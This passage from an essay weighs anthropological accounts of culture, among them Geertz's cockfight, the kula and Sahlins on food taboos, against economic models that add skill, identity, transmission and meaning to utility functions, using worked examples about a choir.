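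A fight changes nobody's rank, so Geertz does not think these men are maximising status instead of money, as a rational-choice theorist might conclude. The most prominent gambling addict in the area, a high-caste man who had sold most of his land to pay for his habit, still received all the public deference due to his caste. A victory affirms a man's standing for a moment. Men remember for years the day they beat a particular rival's best bird, but rarely how much they won.

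Geertz concludes that the cockfight is closer to a play than to a contest for prizes. The Balinese normally avoid open conflict, and in the ring they can see the envy and rage beneath their good manners, much as an audience at *Macbeth* can learn what it is like to gain a kingdom and lose one's soul. He calls the cockfight "a story they tell themselves about themselves". He adds that watching fights helps form these feelings as well as display them. If so, the men's preferences are endogenous, meaning that the practice a modeller wants to explain has partly produced them.

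None of this refutes the idea of a utility function. Geertz concedes in a footnote that even Bentham did not limit utility to money, and that it might be better to say his own argument denies that utility is the same as wealth. He also writes that the gain in significance "more than compensates" for the economic cost, which is how an economist would describe a trade-off. In the example with square roots, the bet would be worthwhile if anything about the fight were worth at least 1.1 points to the bettor. But to predict which cock a man will back, an economist would need to know about the descent groups, and would probably have to learn about them from someone like Geertz. Geertz wished that a decision theorist would come and work out how the odds move.

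The essay gives weaker evidence that the betting was as reckless as Bentham's example. Geertz does not report what the bettors owned. A stake of 500 ringgits split among an owner and eight allies comes to less than three weeks' wages each, and he says regular bettors on the big matches roughly broke even over time.

### Other readings of the cockfight

Geertz gives figures for the bets but hardly any to support his account of what they mean. Favourites won 12 of the 23 matches with a central bet above 60 ringgits and 21 of the 34 below it. He takes this as a sign that owners choose more equal birds when the stakes are high, but a difference of that size between such small groups could easily be chance. He also lists 17 facts about kinship, status and betting, and remarks that he will simply pronounce them to be facts, although he has numbers and examples to support them. *Deeper Play* (2015)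 makes a related complaint, that Geertz's essay describes very few particular events after its first few pages.

Vincent Crapanzano, in Clifford and Marcus's collection *Writing Culture* (1986), objected that Geertz attributes feelings to "the Balinese" in general without showing that any particular Balinese man had them. The anthropologist Mark Hobart, in *Who Do You Think You Are?*, finds some of this criticism apt, but thinks Geertz's critics are just as quick to fit other people into Western ideas of the self. He also asks why culture should be about meaning at all. This question is a problem for anyone who wants to use Geertz against the economists, because "people need meaning above all" is as sweeping a claim about human nature as "people maximise utility". Geertz took the claim about meaning from Max Weber rather than from his observations of cockfights.

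Gottowik, in *Teaching Clifford at Unud*, describes a more direct test. He spent twelve sessions reading the essay, paragraph by paragraph, with postgraduates at Udayana University in Bali. The Balinese students were harder to convince than those from elsewhere in Indonesia. Some said that Bali has more important things than cockfights, and others said that cockfights were done differently in their villages. One student, whose doctor had advised him to fight his cocks more often for his child's health, pointed out that Geertz could not explain this advice. The Balinese students also rejected Geertz's claim that "cock" has the same double meaning in Balinese as in English, since the usual Balinese words for the bird lack the second meaning. Gottowik found the essay more persuasive the longer he worked on it, but wondered whether its interpretation in terms of status could hold without the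 one in terms of masculinity.

The students' objections do not settle whether Geertz's interpretation is right. The students were at university a generation or more later, some of them had no interest in cockfighting, and people can misunderstand their own customs. But if the interpretation can be right even when the people it describes reject it, it is hard to say what would count against it. Critics make the same complaint about utility functions.

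Geertz may also have missed other Balinese motives. According to *Negara Ubud*, Margaret Wiener argued in 1995 that his work on the old royal courts misread a search for magical power as competition over status. Her criticism concerns a different book, but Geertz himself reports that every cockfight begins as a blood sacrifice to demons, and he gives the sacrifice much less weight than the rivalries around the ring.

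*Deep Pockets* describes a cockfight that John Lindquist watched on Kundur, an Indonesian island near Singapore, about forty years after Geertz's fieldwork. The ring was behind a brothel, with an entrance fee and a police officer standing nearby. The gamblers were mostly visitors from Singapore. Two of them, counting at least a dozen hundred-dollar notes, told him they came because they could gamble there and the women were cheap. Lindquist saw people brought together by an illegal economy, with no shared culture for the fight to express. A simple utility model would describe the gamblers' motives quite well on Kundur but badly in Geertz's village, although the birds, the spurs and the law against the fights were much the same in both places.

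### The kula ring

On the islands off the eastern end of New Guinea, men once crossed open sea in canoes to exchange shell ornaments that most of them rarely wore. Red necklaces travelled clockwise around the ring of islands and white armbands counterclockwise. A man gave a necklace to a partner on another island, often a partner for life, and later received an armband of about the same worth. He kept it for a while and then had to pass it on. Hann and James note in *Argonauts Revisited* that the shells' value depends on their unique histories, so a chemically identical armband that no famous man had held would be worth much less.

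Bronisław Malinowski studied this system, the kula, during long fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands in the 1910s. On the same voyages, the islanders bartered ordinary goods and haggled over them, but nobody could haggle over a kula shell. The giver of the return gift decided what was fair, and the islanders despised a man who conducted his kula as if it were barter. In both cases a man gives one thing and receives another, but only people who know the practice can tell a noble exchange from a vulgar one.

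In the preface to Malinowski's *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922), the anthropologist James Frazer hoped that the book would put an end to "Primitive Economic Man", a figure who wanted only gain and whom Frazer described as wearing the "cast-off garments of Mr. Jeremy Bentham". He allowed that the figure might be harmless as an abstraction. The French sociologist Marcel Mauss drew on the kula, the exchange Malinowski had described, in *The Gift* (1925). He argued that gifts in many societies look voluntary but carry three obligations: to give, to accept and to give in return. Someone who fails in any of these loses standing or insults a partner. Because gifts create a bond between people, a choir's conductor might be pleased with a bottle of wine from the altos but offended by its price in cash.

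Malinowski's evidence counts heavily against a model in which people want only material goods. But the men who took part in the kula also acted in their own interest. They competed for famous shells, flattered their partners and used magic to make them generous. His evidence also came mainly from one group of islands and from men's activities. When Annette Weiner worked in the Trobriands in the 1970s, she found that women exchanged great quantities of banana-leaf bundles and skirts after a death, and that Malinowski had largely missed the importance of this exchange.

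Anthropologists argued for decades over whether economic theory applied to practices like these. Karl Polanyi began the dispute in *The Great Transformation* (1944). He distinguished a formal meaning of "economic", which concerns rational choice among scarce means, from a substantive meaning, which concerns how people get a living from nature and from one another. He thought the two coincide in market societies, because people there earn their living by making such choices. Elsewhere people mostly depend on reciprocity, as in the kula, or on redistribution, where a chief or a state collects goods and hands them out. Paul Bohannan and George Dalton took Polanyi's side and became known as substantivists.

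Their opponents, the formalists, who included Raymond Firth and Harold Schneider, replied that scarcity exists everywhere and that people can economise on anything they value, including leisure, solidarity and prestige. A Trobriander with one famous armband and three eager partners can give it to only one of them, and an economist can ask how he chooses. The substantivists replied, as critics of utility functions often do, that a theory in which people can maximise anything will fit whichever partner he picks.

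Formalists and substantivists were each right about a different question. Formal analysis can help predict which partner will get the armband, if the analyst first specifies what the man giving it wants. Researchers later used bargaining experiments in small societies to test the crude assumption that people want only goods for themselves. Formal analysis cannot explain the rule that armbands go one way and necklaces the other. The substantivists could describe that rule, but they overstated the difference between "primitive" and modern economies, as the altos' bottle of wine suggests.

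### Acting for a result and acting for a value

Geertz drew on Weber for the idea that people need to find their lives meaningful, but Weber's classification of action in *Economy and Society* is more useful for a theory of motives. A person's action is instrumentally rational if she chooses means by their likely consequences and weighs her ends against one another. Weber saw the economists' principle of marginal utility as one way of weighing ends. Her action is value-rational if she does it because duty, honour, loyalty, religion or beauty requires it, whether or not it succeeds. Weber also included action from emotion and from habit, and thought that most real behaviour mixes the four types.

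Suppose the diocese plans to close the choir's church. One singer campaigns against the closure because she thinks the campaign may work, and another because keeping quiet would be disloyal. They sign the same petitions and go to the same meetings. When the bishop announces that the decision is final, the first singer stops campaigning and the second continues. A modeller who had only the record of their behaviour before the announcement would have had no reason to give them different utility functions, but a fieldworker could have asked them why they were campaigning.

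Their answers might have misled her, since people like to give noble reasons. But observers can test the distinction, because it implies that the second singer will be less sensitive to the chance of success. Weber remarked that value-rational action always looks irrational from the instrumental point of view, and that the more absolute the value, the more irrational the action looks.

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon, who is often classed with the rational-choice theorists, built on Weber's distinction. He agreed with them that sociologists should explain what groups do by individuals' reasons, but denied that these reasons always concern consequences. One vote almost never decides an election, so voting seems pointless if only its effects count. Boudon thought that many people vote because they believe in democracy and think that voting follows from that belief.

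The American sociologist James Coleman kept closer to economics. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) he tried to derive norms from self-interest. If one alto skips rehearsals, the other singers sound worse, so they all have an interest in controlling her attendance. Coleman argues that a rule against absence will arise if the singers who benefit from it can also share the burden of enforcing it. This is a good explanation of attendance rules, and it refutes the claim that rational-choice theorists must treat norms as given. It works less well for the rule that the choir sings the psalm before the anthem, since nobody would be worse off if the singers had learned the opposite order.

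### Why steak costs more than tongue

Marshall Sahlins (1978), in *Culture and Practical Reason*, went further than Polanyi by applying the argument to modern America. Americans eat cattle and pigs but are horrified at the thought of eating horses and dogs, which would also nourish them. Sahlins thought the reason was symbolic, and that the closer an animal is to being a person, the less edible it seems. Dogs live in the house and have names, horses have names and work with people, and pigs and cattle are more distant from people. He saw the same principle in how Americans value the parts of a single animal. A cow has far more steak than tongue, yet steak costs more, because Americans rank muscle above organs, which remind them too much of their own.

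He argued from this that nothing is useful in itself, only for some purpose. A horse's physical properties allow people to ride, race, worship or eat it, but do not determine which they will want to do. A cultural scheme determines that choice, so the scheme comes before utility and utility cannot explain it.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because practical advantage might explain where the scheme came from. Serpell (2011), in *One Man's Meat*, describes a debate of more than a century in which one camp traces food taboos to health, ecology or other practical reasons. Marvin Harris, the best-known member of that camp, argued that Indian farmers gain more from living cows, which pull ploughs and give milk and dung, than from beef. He thought Americans had never taken to horsemeat because beef and pork were cheaper. But Serpell also reports that meat is the most prized kind of food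 in most cultures and by far the most likely to be taboo, and that the choice of forbidden animals varies unpredictably from place to place. If practical reasons fully explained the taboos, someone who knew a place's climate and livestock should be able to predict which animals its people refuse to eat.

Sahlins's scheme also has trouble predicting it. The French name their horses and still eat some of them. In the Andes, people have long kept guinea pigs in the kitchen, close to the family, and served them at feasts. Sahlins could no doubt describe a different scheme for each of these places, but if anthropologists can find a scheme behind any diet, they have much the same problem as economists who can find a utility function behind any choice.

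Whatever the origin of the taboo, Sahlins shows that an American shopper's utility function starts from a list of possible dinners, which the economist has taken from her culture without explaining it. He has not shown that utility models are false. A shopper with a fixed budget will buy less steak when its price rises, as an economist would predict, and her refusal to buy dog at any price is easy to put into a utility function. Leaving the list unexplained matters little for predicting next month's beef sales, but it matters a great deal for understanding why there is a market in beef and none in dog meat, or whether a market in dog meat might exist in a hundred years.

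### Making people, and making distinctions

The anthropologist David Graeber thought economists had production backwards. In *It is value that brings universes into being* (2013), he follows Marx in arguing that people who produce goods also produce social relations, and so produce one another. He considers capitalism perverse because it treats human beings chiefly as a means of creating wealth, when wealth should be a means of creating human beings. By this standard, a choir's main product may be the singers it trains.

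Graeber traces the idea back to Johann Gottfried von Herder, who objected in the eighteenth century to philosophers who imagined that early humans all wanted the same things and fought over them. Herder thought that peoples pursue different things, such as order and security among the Egyptians, or political freedom and artistic contests among the Greeks, and that these pursuits shape what they can see and feel. His portraits of these peoples are crude. Graeber also makes a sweeping claim when he follows Marx in saying that nobody in the ancient world asked which conditions would create the most wealth. Xenophon came fairly close to asking this in his proposals for raising the revenues of Athens.

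In *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value* (2001), Graeber defined value as the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves. They usually need other people for this, since a medal, a kula armband or a solo in the Christmas concert shows an action's importance only to those who recognise it. A utility function doesn't include these other people unless a modeller adds them. Graeber also saw Marx's theory of value as an attempt to explain why people who make their world together every day end up with one that few of them like. Utility theorists can help here, because game theorists have studied for decades how individually sensible choices, such as each choir singer accepting an extra shift, can lead to an outcome that few of them want.

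The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu offers utility theorists more support, because he treated taste as a means of competing for status. *Distinction* (1979) draws on a 1960s survey of 1,217 people in France, which included questions about their furniture, food and favourite music. University teachers and artists were far more likely than manual workers to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers favoured *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that educated families pass on a "cultural capital" of knowledge and manners, which their children later use to gain good jobs, useful friends and respect. If he is right, economists can treat listening to Bach partly as an investment.

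The survey shows that taste goes with class and education, but not that people gain anything from their tastes, and Bach may have been unusually respected in 1960s France. Bourdieu also denied that people calculate these returns. He thought their upbringing gives them a "habitus", a set of dispositions that makes the tastes of their own class feel natural. An economist could answer that people may behave as if they were investing without knowing it, but would still have to find out which tastes carry prestige, in which circles and for how long, because a taste for polyphony brings prestige only where other people already admire it. Those admirers will probably be more impressed by a singer who grew up with a piano at home and sincerely loves Byrd than by a colleague who took up Byrd last year to impress them.

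## Economic models that put culture inside the utility function

An economist can represent a love of Renaissance polyphony by assigning it a high utility, but this does not explain how people come to love polyphony or why they continue to. Since the 1970s, economists have tried to explain how such tastes form and last by adding skill, identity, upbringing or the desire for a meaningful life to their models. Some utility function will fit anything a person does, so these additions are useful only if they rule out some behaviour.

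### Stigler and Becker on learning to listen

The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall noticed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger her taste for it is likely to become. If tastes change this way, behaviour is harder to explain by changes in prices and incomes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker argue that the listener's taste need not have changed. They treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, comparing them to the Rocky Mountains.

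Stigler and Becker separate what people buy from what they enjoy. A listener combines a concert ticket with her time and skill to produce "music appreciation". Her utility is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she enjoys. M depends on the hours she spends on music and on her skill, which Stigler and Becker call a form of capital because past listening and education build it up.

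In a simplified version, enjoyment equals hours times skill. Skill starts at 1, loses 10 per cent each period, and gains 0.05 for every hour of listening. A singer who listens for ten hours a period gets 10 units of enjoyment in the first period. Her skill then becomes 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the same ten hours give her 14 units in the second.

| Period | Skill | Enjoyment from ten hours | Minutes per unit of enjoyment |
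|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 10.0 | 60 |
| Second | 1.40 | 14.0 | 43 |
| Third | 1.76 | 17.6 | 34 |
| Eventually | 5.00 | 50.0 | 12 |

Her utility function is the same throughout. Music has simply become cheaper for her, since each unit of enjoyment takes less time.

An economist who put "taste" in the second column, and let it grow by the same rule, would get an identical table. A record of her enjoyment therefore can't show whether her skill or her taste has grown, but a test of what she can hear in the music might. If she listened more every year and still couldn't follow the tenor line or notice a wrong entry, that would count against the explanation by skill. The choice of explanation also affects what counts as a loss. If a singer loses interest in sacred music over ten years, Taylor would ask whether her new indifference is a mistake. On Stigler and Becker's account, her tastes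 are the same but she has let a skill lapse, so an economist could in principle calculate whether keeping it up would have been worth the effort.

In the second period, the singer needs only about seven hours to get ten units of enjoyment, so she could listen less and enjoy music as much as before. Her hours will rise only if needing less time per unit makes her want more than 14 units, which means that her demand is elastic. Stigler and Becker infer that people whose listening grows with experience will cut back sharply if music becomes more expensive. They think the opposite happens with heroin. Each dose makes later doses less effective, so use grows among people whose demand for euphoria hardly falls as it becomes more expensive, and a higher heroin price barely reduces their use.

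This prediction could easily fail. It implies that well-paid evening work would fairly easily draw away a singer who has given the choir more time every year, which most choir secretaries would probably doubt.

Stigler and Becker apply the same reasoning to custom. They argue that when surroundings change permanently, older people adapt less than the young because they have more skill invested in the old ways and fewer years to benefit from new ones. If the choir switched to film songs, its veterans would therefore resist most. Loyalty to the old repertoire would produce the same pattern, so the resistance alone would not show which explanation was correct.

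Stigler and Becker treat fashion as a way of producing "social distinction", the sum of what a person's surroundings contribute and what she adds by her own efforts. When her neighbours take up a fashionable novelist, her surroundings contribute less, and she has to read him too to keep the same distinction. This resembles Bourdieu's account of taste as a contest for status. Stigler and Becker conclude that rich countries will give more attention to fashion than poor ones even if their people have the same tastes, because a general rise in incomes makes everyone spend more to keep up.

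This account assumes that people already enjoy "music appreciation", and Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation of "why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart". It also treats musical skill as a single quantity, although experience of listening to fugues is of limited help in appreciating West African drumming. A modeller has to find out from musicians which skills help listeners appreciate a particular tradition.

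### Akerlof and Kranton on identity

Suppose a choir has an unwritten rule that choristers don't resign in Lent. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, bring such rules into the utility function with an extra term, I, for a person's identity or self-image:

U = U(her actions, other people's actions, I)

Her identity depends on the same actions and on the social categories she recognises, such as "chorister" and "professional". Each category has prescriptions for how its members should behave and an ideal of what they should be like. A chorister who resigns in Lent loses some of her self-image because she has broken a prescription. An alto who can't read music may lose some even if she attends faithfully, because she falls short of the ideal.

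For example, suppose the singer values her evenings in the choir at 5 points and a paid job on the same evenings at 7. If she would lose 3 points of identity by resigning in Lent, the job is worth only 4 to her until Easter, so she stays. She takes the job after Easter, when the penalty disappears. A friend who is filling in for a sick alto, and doesn't think of herself as a chorister, would leave at once. The model therefore predicts who will leave and when, which can't be predicted from the women's pay and love of music alone.

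A person's utility also depends on what other people do. In Akerlof and Kranton's example, a man who wears a dress threatens other men's sense of being men, and they may respond. Likewise, if one alto resigned in Lent, the other altos might feel that being a chorister meant less, and ignore her in public to restore its meaning. Resigning would then reduce her utility through their treatment of her as well as through her own guilt.

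The best evidence that Akerlof and Kranton cite for the added term comes from psychology experiments with labels as arbitrary as "odd" and "even". Subjects were more likely to reward people who shared their label, even when their choices were anonymous and did not affect their own payoffs. The experimenters assigned the labels at random beforehand, so they did not have to infer anyone's category from the behaviour they wanted to explain.

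Akerlof and Kranton's telephone survey is weaker evidence. They described a female carpenter whose male colleague baited and teased her, and 84 per cent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that he did so because he felt less masculine. This shows that most people find the explanation plausible, but they may be wrong about his motive.

The identity term also differs from a fear of punishment. Coleman explains rules against absence by the other singers' ability to enforce them. Akerlof and Kranton's chorister follows prescriptions mostly to preserve her self-image, so she should practise at home even if nobody will ever know. A choir could test this by asking members to record their practice on a device that reports only the choir's total.

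Understanding Society's *Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012) accepts that identities and normative commitments shape ordinary decisions, but argues that adding "utilities" for them is not an adequate way to model this. One difficulty is that a large enough gain can then outweigh any prescription. In the example, a job worth 9 points would be worth 6 after the identity loss, so the singer would resign in Lent. That may be quite accurate for a rule about resignations or black shoes, but it poorly describes someone who acts from commitment in Sen's sense and does not weigh her duty against other gains at all.

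The categories and prescriptions come from outside the model, at least in its simplest version. Akerlof and Kranton recognise that people sometimes choose their categories, and that others may try to change them, as Marlboro's makers did in their cigarette advertisements. They suggest that choosing an identity may be the most important economic decision a person makes. But the singer can choose to be a chorister only because the category already exists, and an economist has to learn from the choir that members shouldn't leave during Lent.

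### Bisin and Verdier on what parents pass on

Many choristers are the children of choristers. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models how a taste passes from one generation to the next. Each family has one parent and one child, who is born without a taste. The child may acquire the parent's taste. If not, the child copies an adult chosen at random from the whole population.

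In a hypothetical town of 1,000 families, 200 parents love choral singing and 800 are indifferent to it. Those who love it pass on their taste directly with probability 0.5, and indifferent parents pass on their indifference with probability 0.3.

- Half the singers' children take up singing from their parents. The rest copy a random adult, who is a singer one time in five. Altogether 60 per cent of them sing, which makes 120 children.
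- Of the other families' children, 70 per cent copy a random adult, and a fifth of those choose a singer. This makes 14 per cent, or 112 children.

The next generation therefore has 232 singers. If q is the share of singers and d₁ and d₂ are the two rates of direct transmission, the change in q is

q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂) = 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032

and the share rises from 0.2 to 0.232.

If the two rates never changed, the whole town would eventually sing. Bisin and Verdier instead let parents choose how hard to try to pass on their tastes. They assume "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own preferences. A singer therefore wants her son to sing even if he would be happier playing football. She tries hardest when singers are rare, because he is unlikely to pick up the taste from anyone else. As singers become more common, parents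 who sing try less and indifferent parents try harder.

In a simple version, where the cost of effort is half its square, the sizes of the two groups end up proportional to how strongly each wants children like themselves. If singers care twice as much as the others, they settle at two-thirds of the town. Both tastes survive, whereas in models of evolutionary selection where each taste brings a fixed number of children, the taste with more children takes over.

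The result depends on families being able to pass on a trait without outside help. Bisin and Verdier also consider a case called "It takes a village to raise a child", in which a parent succeeds directly only if the child's first role model outside the family has the same trait. A small minority's trait then usually dies out. If both groups care equally about passing on their traits, any trait that starts with less than half the population disappears. Four-part singing is probably closer to this case, since a single family can't sing much of the repertoire on its own.

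A researcher could find out which version fits by comparing rates of direct transmission. If a minority cares as much as the majority, its rate will be higher than the majority's in the first version and lower in the second. In the example, 60 per cent of singers' children sing and copying alone would have produced 20 per cent, so the rate for singers is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. This calculation would overstate the parents' influence if singers' children also inherited a good ear or met more singers than other children did. Economists have mostly applied such models to religion, ethnicity and the children of migrants, where they can at least count who belongs to which group.

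Bisin and Verdier also argue that parents waste effort, because the two groups' efforts partly cancel out. If singers cut their rate from 0.5 to 0.2 and the others cut theirs from 0.3 to zero, the next generation would still contain 232 singers. But parents in the model care about their own child, and a singer's child would now sing with a probability of 36 per cent instead of 60. An indifferent parent's child would be indifferent with a probability of 80 per cent instead of 86. Since each parent had already chosen the effort that suited her best, she would lose more than she saved in effort. The argument works only if parents care about how many people in the town sing and not about whether their own child does.

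### The economics of meaning

None of these models has a term for the feeling that singing makes life worthwhile. Karlsson, Loewenstein and McCafferty (2004), in *The Economics of Meaning*, argue that the desire for meaning drives much economic activity and that economists have largely ignored it. They distinguish four things people might want when they seek meaning, and rank them by how easily a utility-maximising model can include them.

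The easiest case is finding out what one wants. Suppose the singer values the job at 7 and thinks the choir is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to her. The choir's average is 6, so she would take the job if she had to decide today. If she could try the choir for a season first, she would stay if it proved to be worth 10 and otherwise take the job, for an average of 8.5. Finding out is therefore worth up to 1.5 points to her. Economists use the same calculation to work out what a geological survey is worth to an oil company.

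People may also extend their sense of self to other people or other times. The singer may care what happens to the choir fifty years after her death, and her utility function can include that as easily as tomorrow's weather. She may also want to make sense of her life, usually by telling a story about it. This is harder to include because the value of an episode depends on its place in the story. For example, the value of a year of dull rehearsals depends on whether the choir then gives a triumphant concert or collapses.

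The assertion of free will is the hardest motive for these models to represent. The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* insists that a man would deliberately harm himself to prove that he is not a piano key played by the laws of nature. A modeller can add utility for defying predictions, but such a man would then want to defy the improved prediction too.

Loewenstein (2009), in *That Which Makes Life Worthwhile*, describes his father, who was interned in a French prisoner-of-war camp and was so hungry that he dug up worms to eat. His father later called it the peak experience of his life. Any measure of moment-to-moment feelings would record those months as dreadful. His father's choices wouldn't reveal their value either, because he did not choose to be a prisoner. Loewenstein admits that memory tends to blot out misery, but thinks it would be wrong to dismiss such judgements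 altogether. He also suggests a fifth meaning of "meaning", the experience of a wide range of emotions, which may be why people pay to see tragedies.

In *The under-appreciated drive for sense-making* (2016), Chater and Loewenstein try to formalise the third item on the list. They measure how much sense something makes by the length of its shortest description, given what a person already knows. Suppose a motet baffles the singer until someone tells her that the basses have the sopranos' tune backwards. She can now describe two parts with one tune and a rule, so the piece makes more sense, and in their theory this is pleasant in itself. Their formula for the utility of a new piece of information is

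α × absolute utility + β × change in how good life seems + γ × change in how much sense it makes

where absolute utility depends on how good life seems and how much sense it makes once she has the information. The weights α, β and γ are constants, and losses count for more than gains of the same size.

Chater and Loewenstein apply the theory to art, suggesting that a work seems shallow when understanding it explains nothing else, as with a solved Sudoku, and deep when it changes how people understand the rest of their lives. The theory also predicts that, if losses count double, false alarms should leave people worse off than no news. Suppose the singer hears that a donor has rescued the choir, which improves her view of her life by 3 points, and then learns that the rumour was false. She gains 3 points and then loses 6. If she instead hears a false rumour that the choir will close, she loses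 6 and then gains 3, so she ends up 3 points down either way. People who have felt elated for days after a medical scare came to nothing may doubt this prediction.

The measure is harder to check. Chater and Loewenstein acknowledge that no computer program can find the shortest description of everything. The length also depends on the listener's background knowledge, which is how culture enters the formula. The hint about the basses, for example, is useless to someone who has never heard of a musical part.

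A Dutch survey suggests that people distinguish meaning from happiness. Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich (2026), in *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, questioned 2,608 people of working age. Almost half rated a meaningful life at least as important to them as a happy one. Each respondent also judged the lives of three imaginary 40-year-olds, whose family, work and income varied at random. Having children made a life seem more meaningful but no happier, while a higher income made it seem happier but no more meaningful.

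The researchers then used these judgements to predict how people who put meaning first would live. As expected, these people were less likely to have high incomes or jobs in finance and more likely to work in healthcare. But contrary to the prediction, they were also less likely to have children. Berendsen and colleagues point out that people who put meaning first were less likely to have partners. A comparison limited to couples could test whether this is the reason. The failed prediction is rather encouraging, because it shows that a model with a separate term for meaning can be found wrong. None of the features that varied in the imaginary lives involved art, so the survey did not measure how much a choir would add.

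Berendsen and colleagues describe a study by Lagakos and others (2025) of life narratives that older Americans wrote in the 1930s. Family, work and contributions to the community seemed especially important to a meaningful life. Such narratives help economists discover what belongs in a utility function, but are less useful for deciding how much weight each thing should get, since people may leave out whatever doesn't fit the story.

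### Throsby's two kinds of value

A town council can estimate what its choir is worth by adding ticket sales to what residents say they would pay to keep the choir going. Asking residents this is called contingent valuation. If 2,000 households would each pay £10 a year and tickets bring in £5,000, the choir is worth £25,000 a year. This figure includes the choir's value to people who never attend but like knowing that it exists.

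The Australian economist David Throsby doubts that such a total can be complete. In *Determining the Value of Cultural Goods* (2003), he accepts contingent valuation as a way to measure demand outside the market, but asks whether it misses some of the value of cultural goods. He had already separated economic value from cultural value in *Economics and Culture* (2001). Cultural value includes aesthetic, spiritual, social, historical and symbolic value, and authenticity. If half the households moved away, the choir's economic value would drop by £10,000, but it would be odd to conclude that its music had become less beautiful or its history shorter.

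Kaszynska's *Cultural value and economic value in arts and culture* describes a stronger position held by some cultural economists. They argue that better surveys would not solve the problem, because cultural value does not always divide into amounts of utility for separate people. A defender of the usual method can reply that residents are free to value the choir as a whole, including what it does for the town. But this asks them what they think is good rather than what they want, and their answers to the two questions may differ. Someone bored by Schoenberg might sincerely believe that a city would be worse off without his music.

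In *The Economic and Cultural Value of Paintings*, Throsby and Zednik (2014) surveyed people's reactions to a group of paintings to find out whether people see a work's value to society as separate from its value to themselves, and whether money captures both. According to the critic Jonathan T.D. Neil (2014), they concluded that economic and cultural value are related but not perfectly correlated.

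An imperfect correlation between ratings of cultural value and willingness to pay is weak evidence that they are two kinds of value. Readings from two bathroom scales also correlate imperfectly, though both measure weight. Differences in income can also weaken the correlation, since a rich visitor and a poor one may admire a painting equally but offer very different sums for it. The evidence would be stronger if the same people, asked twice, consistently ranked one painting first for its cultural value and another first for what they would pay.

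Throsby's distinction does not rule out utility functions altogether. A council could score every proposal on economic and cultural value and maximise a weighted total. But it could not base the cultural scores on residents' willingness to pay. It would probably have to get them from people who know the repertoire and whose judgements others can challenge, and it would have to defend the weights.

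### When an added term explains nothing

Some critics of contingent valuation also object that an expanded utility function is empty. Many people who offer money to protect a forest or a cathedral say they feel they ought to. Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson, who wrote a standard book on the method in 1989, replied that such people "obtain utility from satisfying internalised social norms" and are therefore acting in their own interest. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann call this "definitional egoism". If doing one's duty yields utility by definition, no sacrifice could count as evidence against self-interest.

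Akerlof and Kranton take nearly the same position when they say that a person maximises a utility function like theirs whether or not she realises it. Stigler and Becker called their own hypothesis "trivial" because it only amounts to applying economists' usual logic as widely as possible. Before publication, their journal editor complained that the passages on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to contain anything refutable. This was too harsh on the addiction passage, which has a testable implication, that rising prices will drive away devoted music listeners faster than heroin users. The complaint was fairer about fads, where "distinction" can mean either a wish to stand out or a wish to fit in.

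Adding a term for identity to the utility function helps explain behaviour only if the economist measures identity separately from that behaviour. Suppose a chorister resigns in Lent, contrary to the prescription. If an economist concludes from her resignation that she must have stopped thinking of herself as a chorister, no behaviour could contradict the model. But if he had asked all thirty singers in January how they saw themselves, and she had said she strongly identified as a chorister, her resignation would show that the model was wrong about her.

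By this standard, the identity model does best in the experiments with random labels, and the skill model would do well if researchers tested people's hearing. Bisin and Verdier's model of parents is harder to test, because an economist can always explain an unexpected mix of tastes by supposing that one group cared more about passing on its tastes than he had thought. He would need a separate measure of how much the parents cared, such as the hours they spent driving children to rehearsals.

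### New art forms

In Florence around 1600, a group of poets and musicians staged the first operas, plays in which the actors sang throughout. Nobody had a taste for opera in 1590, because it did not exist yet. Could any of these models explain how opera came to be invented?

In Bisin and Verdier's model, a taste that nobody holds never appears, because when the share of people who hold it, q, is 0, the change in that share, q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂), is also 0. A modeller can add the first few enthusiasts by hand, but the taste then spreads slowly. If one person in a thousand loves opera, half of the opera-loving parents pass the taste on directly and the other parents make no effort, the share grows by about half in each generation and takes about twelve generations, or roughly three centuries, to reach one in ten. Opera spread faster than that, and Venice had a public opera house by 1637, because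 adults learned to like opera from other adults. In the model, only children acquire tastes.

Stigler and Becker explain why people might want novelty. Fashionable Florentines could gain distinction by spotting early what others would later admire. Stigler and Becker note that this takes a trained eye, but they do not explain which novelties it would pick out. Chater and Loewenstein's theory adds another motive, because a style that listeners fully understand offers no further pleasure of discovery. But it does not explain why the next style was opera rather than a new kind of madrigal. In Akerlof and Kranton's model, someone would have to invent the category "opera singer" before anyone could live up to it.

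Defenders can fairly reply that no musicologist could have predicted opera either, and that a model of demand doesn't have to invent new music. This is a good answer when the model is used to forecast next season's ticket sales, but a weaker one when a utility function is used to judge distant futures, because the function ranks only the outcomes on its list. A Florentine in 1590 could have put a high value on "some new kind of music", but nobody could have used that valuation to choose between paying for the rehearsals of Jacopo Peri's *Dafne* and paying for another set of madrigals.

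## Experiments and surveys on sacred values, meaningful work and art

Experiments cannot refute the bare claim that people maximise something, but they can refute more specific claims: that people care only about their own gains (selfish utility), that their preferences stay the same whatever other people do (stable utility), or that they can rank any two options (complete utility). The evidence would count against utility in general only if people's choices fitted no useful ranking, even after a modeller had described the options sensibly.

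### Bargaining in fifteen small societies

The ultimatum game tests the assumption that people care only about their own money. One player proposes how to split a sum with a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both get their shares, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Two players who want only money, and know this about each other, will settle on the smallest possible offer. University students instead offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, most often exactly half, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

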